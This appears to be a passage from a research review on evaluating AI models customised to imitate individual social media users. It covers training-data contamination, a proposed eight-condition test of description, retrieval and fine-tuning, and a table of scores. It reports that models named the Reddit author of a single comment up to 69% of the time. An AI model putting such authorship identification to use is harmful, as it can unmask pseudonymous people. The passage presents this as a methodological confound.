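A model may already have learned about the test subjects from its training data. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who had written them. It named the right account for 31% of the comments, and for 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts in the past year. The comments were newer than the model's official training cut-off but older than its release, so some may have been in its training data. Claude Opus 5.5, which was released before any of the comments appeared, still named the right account for 17% of them, presumably because it had learned from the writers' older posts.

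Testing on new posts prevents a model from repeating a reply it has already seen, but the model may still know the person. The posts must also date from after the model's release, since later stages of training can include text from after the official cut-off. If a short description is enough for the model to recall a prolific user, retrieval and fine-tuning will seem to add little. Researchers can check for this by asking the model how well it knows each person, and could then report results for familiar and unfamiliar users separately. Opus 5.5 correctly named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know.

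The amount of personal data can also differ between methods. If a description summarises 30 posts and the retrieval store contains 5,000, comparing them tests the data as well as the method. More data doesn't always improve scores. In the archive that Guo and colleagues used, word-overlap scores improved as the researchers added up to about eight years of messages, then levelled off and fell slightly.

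As the earlier experiments showed, it also matters whether the training is pooled or individual, and in which order researchers add the routes.

The choice of model can also mislead. Krabbe and Shi and Guo and colleagues used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Dawkins and colleagues made a fairer comparison by prompting and fine-tuning the same leading commercial model, GPT-4o, but it dates from 2024. Park and colleagues' 2026 revision is more current, but it compared a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with a prompted Claude Opus 5.5, so both the model and the method changed. That comparison is sensible for an operator who can't fine-tune the strongest model, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning does to a given model.

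### A test with eight conditions

A fairer test would use one model and switch the description, retrieval and fine-tuning on or off independently, giving eight conditions. The same older posts from each user would supply the description, the retrieval store and the training data for that user's own adapter. With 200 users and 20 later posts from each, the model would write 8 × 200 × 20 = 32,000 replies.

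Let S(d, r, f) be the average score with each route off (0) or on (1). The average effect of fine-tuning is then

¼ × [S(0,0,1) − S(0,0,0) + S(1,0,1) − S(1,0,0) + S(0,1,1) − S(0,1,0) + S(1,1,1) − S(1,1,0)]

The four differences inside the brackets are worth reporting too, because they show whether fine-tuning still helps once the other routes are in place.

The English experiment by Schwager and colleagues already uses this design, with past replies in place of retrieval. Averaged in this way, fine-tuning reduced Llama 3.1's embedding distance by 0.089, past replies by 0.077 and the biography by 0.031. But the fine-tuning pooled many people's posts, so the new test would have to start all eight conditions from a model already trained on other people's posts. Otherwise the gain measured for a private adapter would include learning how people in general write on X.

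The adapters should also train with the kind of context they will have in use, which requires a separate adapter for each combination of description and retrieval, or 4 × 200 = 800 small training runs.

Twenty replies by one user provide less evidence than 20 independent replies. If the correlation between scores for the same user is 0.1, the 4,000 replies in a condition (20 for each of 200 users) provide as much evidence as 4,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1,400, independent replies. Since every condition uses the same messages, researchers can calculate the difference between two conditions for each user and then analyse the 200 differences. They should also ask some users to answer a few messages again without looking at their first replies, to find out how closely people match themselves.

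Each of the five questions from the beginning needs its own score.

| Question | Score | Who could pass on this score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Does it sound right? | Friends choose between the real and the generated reply without knowing which is which | A twin with the right slang and the wrong opinion |
| Does it take the right position? | Match with the position the user says they took, compared with always guessing the most common one | A twin that is right on popular views and wrong on the user's unusual ones |
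| Does it capture this person? | Fall in the score when the model gets another user's description, records and adapter | A twin that is slightly personal and mostly wrong |
| Does it stay the same? | Repeated questions within and between conversations, compared with changes in the user's own answers | A steady persona that was wrong from the start |
| What else has changed? | Unrelated questions before and after customisation, with an adapter trained on mild posts as a control | A model whose answers were already bad |

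The third score requires extra replies because users on X reply to different messages. In a survey, everybody answers the same questions, so researchers can reassign finished predictions to other people. On X, the model has to generate new replies using the wrong person's material. Doing this in the seven conditions that use personal material adds 28,000 replies.

The last two scores need separate tests, because single replies to old messages can't show drift or a change in the model's answers about vaccines. Asking 100 unrelated questions for every user in every condition would produce 160,000 answers. A random sample of 25 users would reduce that to 20,000, which is enough to find a common side effect but could miss one that comes from only a few users' posts.
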